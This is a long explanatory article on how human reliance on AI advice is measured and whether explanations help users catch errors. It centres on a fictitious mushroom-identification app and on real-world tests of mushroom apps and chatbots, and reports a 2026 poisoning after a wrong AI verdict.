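Suppose someone puts the chance that a mole is dangerous at 20%, an app puts it at 60%, and the person revises their estimate to 30%. They have moved 10 of the 40 points towards the app's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this is the only common measure that extends to answers that are not simple categories. It would have given a dermatologist credit for moving most of the way towards good advice.

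The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Because it uses absolute differences, someone who moved away from the app's advice, from 20% to 10%, would also score 0.25. A high weight is good only if the advice was better than the first estimate, and the formula doesn't measure that.

### Trust questionnaires and final accuracy

Schemmer and colleagues also asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Average trust was about 4.4 on a seven-point scale in both groups, even though the explanations had changed what people did. Participants who reported more trust accepted more right advice but also more wrong advice. The questionnaire therefore measured a general readiness to follow the AI.

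Final accuracy is the most popular measure, and 16 of the 22 reviewed experiments used it. It has the advantage of being close to what users care about. Researchers usually compare it with the accuracy of the person alone and of the aid alone. Whether the pair beats both depends on the two reliance scores and on how often each partner is right when the other is wrong. If the person keeps every answer that the aid agrees with, the pair beats the aid alone when

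relative self-reliance × P > (1 − relative AI reliance) × A

where P is the number of cases in which only the person was right at first, and A is the number in which only the aid was right. The left side counts the aid's errors that the person corrects, and the right side counts the good advice that the person wastes.

Anna passes easily, with 16 against 4. But a novice might be right in only two cases where the app is wrong, and wrong in 30 where the app is right. Even with 90% on both scores, a level the averages in the hotel experiment did not come near, the novice would correct 1.8 of the app's errors and reject three pieces of good advice. Copying the app every time would produce more right answers. High reliance scores therefore don't prove that a person does better than the aid alone.

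### One word, three numbers

Researchers who report "over-reliance" do not always measure the same thing. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three ways of scoring the same decisions. The traditional way uses only the advice and the final answer, so it counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, including those the person would have given anyway. The second comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The third measures how far the technology dominates the person's decision, for better or worse, and expresses the result as odds ratios. It classes switching from a wrong answer to the aid's right one as "beneficial over-reliance", whereas the other two count the switch as a success.

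Different formulas can give very different over-reliance rates for the same person. The app was wrong about 25 of Anna's mushrooms, and her final answer matched it on nine of those, so by the traditional measure she over-relied 36% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues would drop the five cases where she had made the same mistake by herself, which leaves four out of 20, or 20%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the same four cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 10%. A reader comparing two experiments therefore has to check which cases each one counted and what total it divided them by.

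Of the 22 experiments, ten used the traditional approach, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured dominance. Thirteen reported a separate figure for over-reliance, but only eight did for under-reliance, so there is more evidence about people who follow bad advice than about people who reject good advice.

### Comparing a pair with the ideal

Researchers can also calculate how well a person and an aid could do together and measure how far they fall short. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) did this in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* using d′, the signal-detection measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart.

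Suppose a person has a d′ of 1, an aid has a d′ of 2, and their errors are unrelated. If the aid reports how strong its evidence is, the person can add its evidence to their own, weighting each by its d′. On the combined scale, the average dangerous case and the average safe case are (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5 units apart. The random variation has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = √5. Dividing one by the other gives a d′ of √5, or about 2.24. In general, for a person with a d′ of h and an aid with a d′ of a:

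ideal d′ of the pair = √(h² + a²)

This is higher than the 2.06 that Meyer and Kuchar's calculation gives for the same pair, because their aid gives only a verdict and keeps the strength of its evidence to itself. Bartlett and McCarley also worked out what less efficient ways of combining two opinions would achieve. Applied to this pair, and assuming that both kinds of case are equally common, their formulas give:

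| How the person uses the aid | d′ of the pair |
|---|---|
| Weights each partner's evidence by its d′ | 2.24 |
| Gives both partners' evidence equal weight | 2.12 |
| Shifts their own threshold by the right amount after each verdict | 2.06 |
| Leaves every decision to the better partner | 2.00 |
| Follows the aid at random, as often as it is right on average (84%) | 1.81 |
| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 1.45 |

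In three experiments, 113 people sorted images of random blue and orange dots by which colour was more common, and they learned after each image whether they had been right. Each person sorted 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. Participants were told that the aid was correct 93% of the time.

The aid helped, but much less than it could have. Alone, participants recognised about 82% of the mostly orange images and wrongly called about 14% of the mostly blue ones orange. With the aid, these rates were about 90% and 9%. If they had copied the aid every time, they would have averaged 93% and 7%. Across the three experiments, their sensitivity (d′) with the aid was 1.0 below the ideal and 0.29 below what the better of the two, person or aid, would have achieved alone. Their performance was closest to that of someone who follows the aid on a random share of trials equal to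 its average accuracy.

That match was probably a coincidence. Participants moved their threshold in the direction of the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have, which does not fit random following at that rate. Bartlett and McCarley think people weighed the aid's verdict against what they saw, but gave it too little weight.

In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, and the instructions explained that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Participants who saw the number did no better than those who saw only the verdict. A designer who adds a confidence score to a mushroom app therefore cannot assume that anyone will use the score. Awarding points for right answers made no clear difference either.

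Later experiments support the general finding. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a similar task with aids of varying quality. They fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when a novice most needs help. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people who used an aid to compare faces also performed close to the level of the least efficient strategies.

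Because d′ does not depend on where people set their threshold, caution does not lower it, but it also does not measure whether they are cautious enough. The ideal, like Meyer and Kuchar's formula, assumes that errors are unrelated. The experimenters could guarantee this here by generating the aid's evidence at random.

### Errors that nobody could have avoided

Whether Anna could have improved on her scores of 80% depends on what she could have known. Suppose that half of the 40 disputed mushrooms had sharp photographs and half had blurred ones. The app was right about 16 of the 20 mushrooms with sharp photographs and four of the 20 with blurred ones, and nothing else distinguished its good advice from its bad. Anna followed the best available rule, which was to accept the app's answer when the photograph was sharp and keep her own when it was blurred. She could have avoided her four cases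 of over-reliance and four of under-reliance only by luck.

This is why Guo, Wu and colleagues compare people with a rational user in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In each case, the rational user picks whichever recommendation, the person's own or the aid's, has the better expected result. The rational user's score, here 87 right answers, is the benchmark. The baseline, here 75, is the score from always following whichever of the two is right more often overall. Choosing between them case by case could therefore add at most 12 right answers.

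Guo and colleagues then divide a real user's shortfall into two parts. They first calculate the best score that anyone could get while following the aid in the same share of disagreements as the real user. Then:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the user's own rate) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the user's own rate − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

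Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. A third forager, Carla, follows the app in three-quarters of the disagreements, whether the photograph is sharp or blurred.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the app on sharp photographs | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Follows the app on blurred photographs | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
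| Right answers out of 100 | 87 | 63 | 75 |
| Best score at that rate | 87 | 87 | 81 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Ben follows the app as often as he should, but he trusts it on the wrong photographs. A message telling him to trust it more, or to trust it less, wouldn't help. Carla also trusts it on the wrong photographs, and she follows it too often. A general warning about the app would fix at most half of her loss.

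Bansal and colleagues had participants answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations failed to help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because they caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues concluded that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, rather than raise or lower their trust overall.

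They also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was far better than the participants. Even a rational user would have gained almost nothing by consulting their own judgement, so the experiment could not show whether people and AI complement each other. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this by choosing reviews on which the AI was right only half the time, but their study had the hindsight problem. A participant who had known that the AI was right 86% of the time overall, and that people do little better than chance, would sensibly have copied every verdict and scored 0% for relative self-reliance.

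The decision-theoretic method also relies partly on hindsight. To calculate the benchmark, researchers must estimate how likely the aid was to be right in each case, and in most experiments nearly every case is unique. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper limit that treats the outcome of each distinct case as if the rational user could have known it. Their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together. Still, the size of a measured discrimination loss depends partly on how finely the analyst groups the cases.

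### When one error is much worse than the other

Both reliance scores count all errors equally. Two foragers who each accept wrong advice four times in 20 would both score 80% for relative self-reliance, even if one threw away four edible mushrooms and the other ate four poisonous ones. The score doesn't measure this difference in harm, and poisonings among real foragers show why it matters.

The scores can also make sensible caution look like guesswork. Suppose Anna decides that a poisoning is a thousand times as bad as a wasted mushroom. Even with a sharp photograph, at least one disputed mushroom in five is poisonous if she and the app are equally reliable on both kinds, so she throws away every mushroom that either calls poisonous. When they disagree, she therefore follows the app's warnings and overrules its all-clears. If warnings make up half of the app's right verdicts and half of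 its wrong ones in these disagreements, she scores 50% on both measures, the same as someone who tosses a coin.

Guo and colleagues' method can account for some mistakes being worse than others, because an experimenter can score each outcome by how bad it is instead of counting right answers. But the method measures reliance only as a choice between the person's recommendation and the aid's. Someone unsure whether a mushroom is safe to eat, or worried about a symptom, can often ask an expert instead, and an experiment that leaves out this option cannot show whether people use it when they should.

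### Equal accuracy, different scores

People can avoid some of an aid's errors if those errors follow a pattern, so reliance scores depend on which mistakes the aid makes as well as how many. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested this with 46 people, most of whom had little medical knowledge. Participants read lists of symptoms and judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical fever that the instructions described as very rare in Europe. Each participant used two AI tools for 60 patients each. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that both tools were right half the time.

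Although the tools were equally accurate on these cases, the scores differed greatly. Average relative AI reliance was 55% with the balanced tool and 12% with the dengue-prone one, while relative self-reliance was 58% and 75%, respectively. von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the tool's bias and stopped following its advice, even when it was right. This may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. Participants using the dengue-prone tool became more resistant to advice without getting better at judging it. They gave up right answers in 25% of the cases where the advice was wrong, and accepted a correction in only 12% of the cases where it was right.

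A reliance score therefore depends on the people, the aid and the set of cases tested. Retraining a symptom checker on different patients could change its users' scores even if its accuracy stayed the same.

### What deciding first does to the decision

The two-step procedure may change how people respond to advice. Someone who has just committed to an answer has thought about the case and may be reluctant to back down. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered relative AI reliance in their experiment. If so, laboratory results underestimate how readily people follow an app in daily life, where many users point their phone at a mushroom before forming any opinion.

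Direct evidence is mixed on whether people are more accurate when they make their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a third experiment, in which Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the question, and others had to make their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion needs another look, because the best achievable scores differed between the groups.

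The aid may also influence the first decision. In the disease experiment, participants who used the dengue-prone tool increasingly chose dengue even before they saw its advice for a patient. The tool had apparently changed their idea of what dengue looks like. A person's first answer is then more likely to match the tool's mistake, and Schemmer and colleagues' method excludes cases where the two already agree, so the scores would miss some of the tool's most lasting influence.

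Excluding agreements also makes experiments long. Only four of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer count, which is one reason von Felten and colleagues had each participant assess 120 patients. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead collecting answers from people who work without the aid and using them to predict what each aided participant would have answered without it. This removes the need to ask each participant twice, but it replaces their actual first answer with an estimate.

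### Advice in a conversation

All these measures work best when the aid gives one verdict and the person makes one decision. A conversation with a chatbot about a rash may not include a single verdict or a single decision. The chatbot might list four possible causes, ask a question, rule out one cause, and recommend a cream and a doctor's visit if the rash spreads. A user who buys the cream but ignores the part about the doctor has followed some of the advice, but an agreement rate can't record partial agreement. The user's first opinion is also hard to isolate, because the chatbot's early replies influence what the user asks next. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few studies of reliance on language models have mostly avoided these problems by asking people to judge whether single factual statements are true.

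One proposal is that researchers track how much of a chatbot's advice a user has adopted after each turn, and plant errors in its answers to see whether users rely on it less when it is wrong. Researchers would also look at what happens to the user afterwards, days or weeks later if necessary. Under this proposal, someone over-relies if they rely on the chatbot and do not get the outcome they wanted.

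Users care more about outcomes than about matching an answer key, but judging reliance by outcome brings back the problem of luck. A person who stays at home with chest pain because a chatbot called it indigestion will usually be fine, and so would count as having relied appropriately. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether users check the advice, for example by opening a source or asking a follow-up question. This is more useful here because an experimenter can see whether someone checked before acting, however the case turns out.

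## The virtual mushroom hunt experiments

A forager can check an app's answer only against other information, which an explanation from the app might provide. In three experiments with an imaginary mushroom app, psychologists and computer scientists at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, tested whether explanations help lay users. *Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers* (Hinterreiter, Humer et al., 2023) looks back on the whole project. The researchers chose mushrooms because mistakes can be deadly and because many people in Austria and Germany have gathered mushrooms or know someone who does. An app can also try to identify a mushroom from a photograph, although Hinterreiter and colleagues say that reliable identification needs other cues too, such as smell and texture.

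### Four versions of one app

*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment, which was run online with 410 people. Participants imagined gathering mushrooms for a stew with the help of an app called Forestly. For each mushroom, they saw a photograph and the app's analysis, then said whether they thought it was edible and whether they would pick it. The researchers asked both questions because someone might think a mushroom edible and still not want it in the stew. Participants also rated their trust in the app after each mushroom.

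Forestly was fictitious, but its verdicts came from a working image classifier. The researchers took a neural network already trained to recognise many kinds of object and trained it further on several thousand photographs of mushrooms. They made sure it misidentified some mushrooms, then selected a mixture of right and wrong verdicts, using only species that have lookalikes. Forestly's error rate in the experiment therefore reflects their selection and is not evidence of how often real apps err.

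Every participant saw a ranked list of likely species with a percentage for each, whether each species was edible, and an overall edibility score. Half also saw an explanation of each verdict. Separately, half received a short general lesson on how the AI worked. This gave four groups, so the researchers could measure the effects of the explanations and the lesson, each with and without the other.

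People who saw explanations made more correct decisions, and their trust matched the app's reliability better. The lesson had no detectable effect on performance, and neither did knowledge of mushrooms or AI, which the researchers had tested before the hunt. The researchers learned little more from a final test on how AI identifies mushrooms, because people who did well on it had mostly done well on the earlier AI test.

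The result for the lesson counts against Lee and See's idea that information about how an aid works helps people judge when to trust it. A general lesson leaves users to work out which verdicts to doubt, while an explanation is about the particular mushroom they are judging. The researchers tested only one lesson, and a better one might have helped more. Surprisingly, people who knew more about mushrooms did no better, perhaps because the lookalikes were too hard for anyone but an expert to tell apart.

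### An indoor forest

The group repeated the comparison in 2021 at Ars Electronica, a festival of art, technology and society in Linz. They built an indoor forest out of potted ferns, ivy and branches, with wood chips, recorded birdsong and the smell of fir. Visitors walked through it with a tablet, looking for model mushrooms, and scanned a code on each one to see a photograph and Forestly's analysis. After ten mushrooms, the game showed them how their stew had turned out. A single poisonous mushroom ruined the stew, and picking nothing left the player's dinner guests hungry.

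In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) dropped the lesson and compared only the versions of the app with and without explanations. Of 466 visitors, 328 provided usable data. The rest had played together, as many parents and children did, or had run out of time. Visitors with explanations again did better at judging edibility and at deciding what to pick. This time, the explanations did not significantly change visitors' trust in the app or their willingness to accept it.

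The benefit to decisions is therefore better established than the benefit to trust. Explanations in the hotel-review experiment likewise changed what people did but not how much they said they trusted the AI. The size of the benefit in real foraging is harder to estimate. To keep the game short, the researchers used the ten mushrooms whose results had varied most in an earlier test, and explanations can probably help most with those. They would presumably help less with mushrooms that nearly everyone gets right.

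### Heat maps, similar photographs and named features

In both experiments, Forestly explained each verdict with both a heat map and similar photographs. Festival visitors told the researchers they had mostly looked at the photographs, and many seemed to find the heat maps hard to understand. The researchers therefore designed another online experiment to test the two separately, and added a third kind of explanation.

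A heat map shows which parts of a photograph influenced the verdict. The network contains many detectors, each of which responds to some visual pattern and produces a coarse grid of where in the photograph it found that pattern. Grad-CAM, the technique behind Forestly's heat maps, calculates how much the score for a species would rise if a given detector responded more strongly, and uses the answer as that detector's weight. For each spot in the photograph, it then adds up the weighted responses:

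heat = (weight of detector 1 × its response) + (weight of detector 2 × its response) + …

Negative totals count as zero. The app lays the result over the photograph in colour, so a forager can see whether the network used the mushroom or the leaves behind it. But if the colour falls on the cap, the forager still doesn't know which feature of the cap mattered, or whether it led the network to the right answer.

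To find similar photographs, Forestly compared the long lists of numbers that its neural network produced from images. Images that the network treated as alike got similar lists. For each candidate species, the app displayed the training photograph of that species whose list was closest to the list for the user's mushroom. Users could then compare the two pictures without knowing anything about neural networks. But because the app always showed the closest match it had, when it misidentified a poisonous mushroom as an edible lookalike, it could show a very convincing photograph of the lookalike.

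The new explanation named the features the network had responded to. The researchers identified the detectors that contributed most to each verdict, labeled each one in words, and showed the label with a map of where the detector had responded. If the label was "gills", for example, a forager could check whether the highlighted area contained gills.

Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, assigned 501 people to one of these three explanations or to none. Similar photographs improved decisions the most. The researchers concluded that heat maps might be less useful to ordinary users than their wide use suggests.

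The effects also varied from mushroom to mushroom. While preparing the experiments, the researchers noticed that some explanations looked reassuring and others looked suspicious, such as a heat map that highlighted only odd patches of background. They expected reassuring explanations to help when the app was right and suspicious ones to help when it was wrong. The results supported this, particularly for explanations that used similar photographs or named features. An explanation that makes a wrong verdict look right does not help, and could make matters worse.

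Only two of the wrong verdicts came with a similar photograph that looked suspicious. People who saw those photographs did much better on the two mushrooms than people who did not. But because there were only two, both chosen by the researchers, the experiments cannot show how often a real app's mistakes would come with a visible clue.

Experiments with other kinds of image also give reasons to doubt heat maps. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) reports that, for lay users classifying images with an AI, heat maps were in most cases no more useful than three similar examples. A test with 11 machine-learning experts also favoured the examples. In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw explanations for four possible answers about a photograph of a bird and tried to pick the right one. With Grad-CAM heat maps, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the AI had identified the bird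 correctly. When the AI was wrong, and people most needed to disagree with it, they succeeded 26.4% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

### Making errors cheap to find

If an app is right more often than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their scores, including an explanation that is merely persuasive. Higher scores therefore do not prove that an explanation helped anyone spot an error. Researchers have disagreed about whether explanations do more than make users follow the app, and in particular whether they reduce over-reliance.

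Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that they can. In their view, people who accept wrong advice are often making a choice about effort. A person can solve the problem alone, check the aid's answer, or accept it unchecked, and will tend to do whatever offers the best return for the trouble. Put roughly, checking is worthwhile when

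chance the aid is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the error > effort of checking

An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking the AI's advice much easier. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither.

Five experiments with 731 people tested this using mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

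The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. Finding the exit of a maze that large alone is slow, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much quicker. The benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the same route as a list of written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which participants had to trace through the maze square by square.

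In an exploratory test, the researchers also changed the colour of the route from the point where it first crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any wrong answers. The group was small, but the result suggests that people readily reject an AI's answer once they can see that it is wrong.

When 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus, they also over-relied on the AI less if a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions, evidently because they noticed that the highlighted route saved them more effort.

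### When a wrong answer sounds as good as a right one

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), whose law-school questions Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Like Lai and Tan's experiment, nearly all the earlier ones that seemed to show a benefit from explanations were flawed because the AI was far better than the people it advised. Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to its users'.

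The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered the law-school questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a law-school question.

People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations added no detectable benefit. With beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI gave only its confidence, and 88% when it also explained its answer. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

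Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. Seeing several of these mistakes may have made participants warier. Participants learned the right answer after every review, but foragers don't get that feedback after each decision.

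The researchers also tried showing participants the case for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Rejecting a wrong answer improves accuracy only if the person then finds the right one. A forager, however, can leave a doubtful mushroom where it is without identifying it.

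Vasconcelos and colleagues think that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit because the reviews were easy to judge unaided and the arguments about the law-school questions were hard to follow. Wrong answers were also easier to detect in the mazes than in the law-school questions, which seems at least as important. Every wrong answer to a maze came with a route through a wall, so anyone who looked carefully would find the error. For the law-school questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same tone and at about the same length, so a wrong answer sounded as good as a right one. Reading the argument more carefully might still expose the error, but only to someone who could already reason through the question.

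The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort checking took while keeping errors visible, and Bansal and colleagues show what can happen when errors are not visible. Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this point in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

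Mushrooms fall between the mazes and the law-school questions in how easily a user can spot the AI's errors. If Forestly's heat map highlights a patch of moss, the error is as obvious as a maze path drawn through a wall. But if the app confuses a death cap with an edible lookalike and displays a photograph of the lookalike, a novice may see two matching mushrooms and feel reassured. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1.2% of the app's all-clears are wrong and a poisoning is a thousand times as bad as a wasted mushroom. By the rough rule for when to check, checking is worth as much trouble as losing six good mushrooms if it would reveal half of the wrong all-clears, but worth no trouble if it would reveal none, however much the forager has to lose.

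Experts seem to gain more from explanations, perhaps because they can check more. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports experiments in which electronics workers looked for faulty products and radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Both groups performed better when the AI explained its answers than when it gave answers alone, and the factory workers' median error rate with explanations was a fifth of the rate without them. A worker who inspects products every day can recognize a fault once an explanation draws attention to it. Most lay users would not know what to look for on an X-ray, even with the right spot marked.

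### Explanations in words, and the average of many experiments

Much of the advice people now get from AI comes with reasons in fluent prose, which is more like the law-school arguments than the coloured mazes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall reliance became slightly more appropriate, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

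The content of an AI's reasons affects how much people rely on its answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Sources let users check an answer elsewhere, and a contradiction is a visible flaw, like the route through the wall. But a wrong explanation can be consistent, so designers can't rely on contradictions to reveal every mistake.

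*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. These are correlations, and people who were already sceptical may have been keener to see the evidence. Still, they are a reason to distinguish an app's explanation of its verdict from the evidence for it. For a forager, "the cap and stem are typical of a parasol" is an explanation, and a field guide page listing the parasol's poisonous lookalikes is evidence.

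Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI). People with an AI that explained its answers did better than people with no AI by about half a standard deviation. Most of that gain came from the answers. Explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations compared with an AI that gave answers alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people given only the answers.

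Even that estimate may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the added benefit was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Haag also found no significant difference between kinds of explanation. The Linz result that similar photographs helped most could still hold, because what works may depend on how well the explanation suits the task, and comparing photographs suits mushrooms better than, say, loan applications. But given Haag's finding, a designer should not expect similar photographs to be the best explanation everywhere. Because the pooled measure was the share of right answers, it cannot distinguish an explanation that changed nothing from one that helped when the advice was good and did equal harm when it was bad.

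The Linz experiments are therefore among the more encouraging ones. The explanations helped in two quite different settings, even though the control groups also saw percentages and an edibility score rather than just a verdict.

### Playing without poison

Players in these experiments could not be poisoned, and the worst outcome at the festival was a picture of a toxic stew and a suggestion to order pizza. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between versions of the app, because players with and without explanations had equally little to lose. But the share of poisonous mushrooms that players picked can't be used to estimate how many a real forager would take home.

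Real danger might make people more careful. In the maze experiments, a bonus of just 50 cents reduced over-reliance, and a forager has far more at stake. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to serious decisions, because people weigh losses differently from gains. Fear also would not make two similar mushrooms easier to tell apart, but it could improve the outcome by making people leave any mushroom they have doubts about, whether or not the app gives an explanation.

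Like the reliance scores, the count of correct decisions does not reflect how much harm each error does. An explanation that persuaded people to pick more of the edible mushrooms could raise the count without preventing any poisonings. The festival game reflected real priorities better, since one poisonous mushroom spoiled the whole stew, but players saw that result only after making all ten decisions.

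A real hunt also leaves more time to catch a mistake. The game ended when the player picked the mushroom, whereas a forager can still smell it, cut it open or show it to an expert before cooking it. On the other hand, the players never had to take a photograph. The researchers chose the images from hundreds, some supplied by mycological societies. Foragers have to rely on their own phone pictures, and one taken from above may not show the gills or the base of the stem. A similar photograph from the app could then match everything visible in the forager's picture, even though the feature that identifies the mushroom as poisonous is hidden underground.

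## Mushroom identification by apps and chatbots in real foraging

In July 2026, a resident of Guizhou, a province in south-western China, used an AI tool to identify some wild mushrooms and got the answer "non-toxic". The family of three cooked and ate them, and all three were poisoned. Zhang (2026) reported the case for the state broadcaster CCTV in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, but did not name the tool or the species.

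Software can't test a mushroom for poison from a photograph, even though "non-toxic" sounds like a test result. Experts told Zhang that these tools first find the species whose labelled photographs most resemble the new picture, then look up whether that species is poisonous. If they pick the wrong species, they return accurate information about a different mushroom.

The first step also depends on which species the software can recognise. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* (2022) lists one app with over a million downloads that recognised 900 species and another that recognised 210. China alone has about 4,000 recorded species of larger fungi, according to Zhang's experts. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list will misidentify any species not on it, which is one reason to be wary of high laboratory scores. *Combination Ensemble and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for High-Accuracy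 Classification* (2025) reports 97.36% accuracy on 24 species, but all 24 are edible, so the model could only label a death cap as an edible species.

### What a photograph leaves out

The base of the stem can distinguish a deadly species from an edible one. One of Zhang's experts compared a deadly white amanita with the white termite mushroom, a prized edible species. The amanita has a ring around its stem and a cup, called a volva, at the base. The termite mushroom has no ring, and a long root runs from its base down to a termite nest. A forager who snaps the stem at ground level and photographs the cap leaves the volva or root in the soil.

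More pictures would help with the ring and the volva, but not with smell or texture. Common (2026), in *The Best Fungi Identificaton Apps*, lists other evidence that an ordinary photograph may not show, such as spore colour, colour changes in bruised flesh, and microscopic features. Even the visible clues may take up little of the picture, and *Attention-Enhanced Multi-Scale Feature-Wise Linear Modulation for Fine-Grained Poisonous Mushroom Image Recognition* (2026) points out that soil, grass and fallen leaves interfere with them.

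Appearance can also mislead people who have the whole mushroom in front of them. *Application of Graphitized Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes Combined with Orbitrap High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* (2025) reports tests of 45 wild mushroom samples from a part of Guizhou where poisonings are common. Some samples that looked nothing like amanitas contained amanitins, the toxins of the death cap.

### How often apps name the right species

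The older tests are now mainly of historical interest. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) tested three phone apps on pictures of 78 specimens. People had sent these to the poisons centre and the botanic gardens in Victoria, Australia, in 2020 and 2021, and an expert had confirmed each species. Each app identified between 30% and 44% of the poisonous specimens, according to a summary by the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology. Mushrooms that reach a poisons centre are a reasonable sample of the ones that worry people, though not of what grows in the woods.

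A larger test, published in *npj Science of Food* in 2026, covered 12 identification tools, over 100 photographs and close to 60 species. The South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports that the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, when the light was poor, or when the mushroom was a young button. According to the newspaper, the software produces a ranked list of probabilities but shows users a single name with no indication of uncertainty.

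The large gap between the best tool's result and the 2023 results does not establish a trend of improvement, because the two tests used different mushrooms and the 30% to 44% covers only the poisonous ones. Neither error rate measures danger, since confusing two edible milkcaps counts as much as confusing a death cap with something edible. The scoring system Common used to compare six apps has the same limitation. An app gets one point if its first suggestion is right and 0.6 if the right answer comes fourth, whatever the first three were. A correct fourth suggestion does not help a forager who acts on the first.

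App makers' own accuracy figures are even harder to interpret. The App Store page for *Mushroom Identifier* advertises 95.07% accuracy and more than 5,000 species. The same page invites users to photograph an insect and promotes one of the largest databases of insect images. The maker seems to have adapted the text, and perhaps the accuracy figure, from an insect app.

### What chatbots answer

General-purpose chatbots can now also identify mushrooms. In September 2026 the software company Quesma tested various models on 1,040 photographs of 55 species, both edible and poisonous. The photographs came from a Danish collection in which experts had verified the species names. For each photograph, the models had to reply with only their five most likely species. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, put the right species first 64% of the time.

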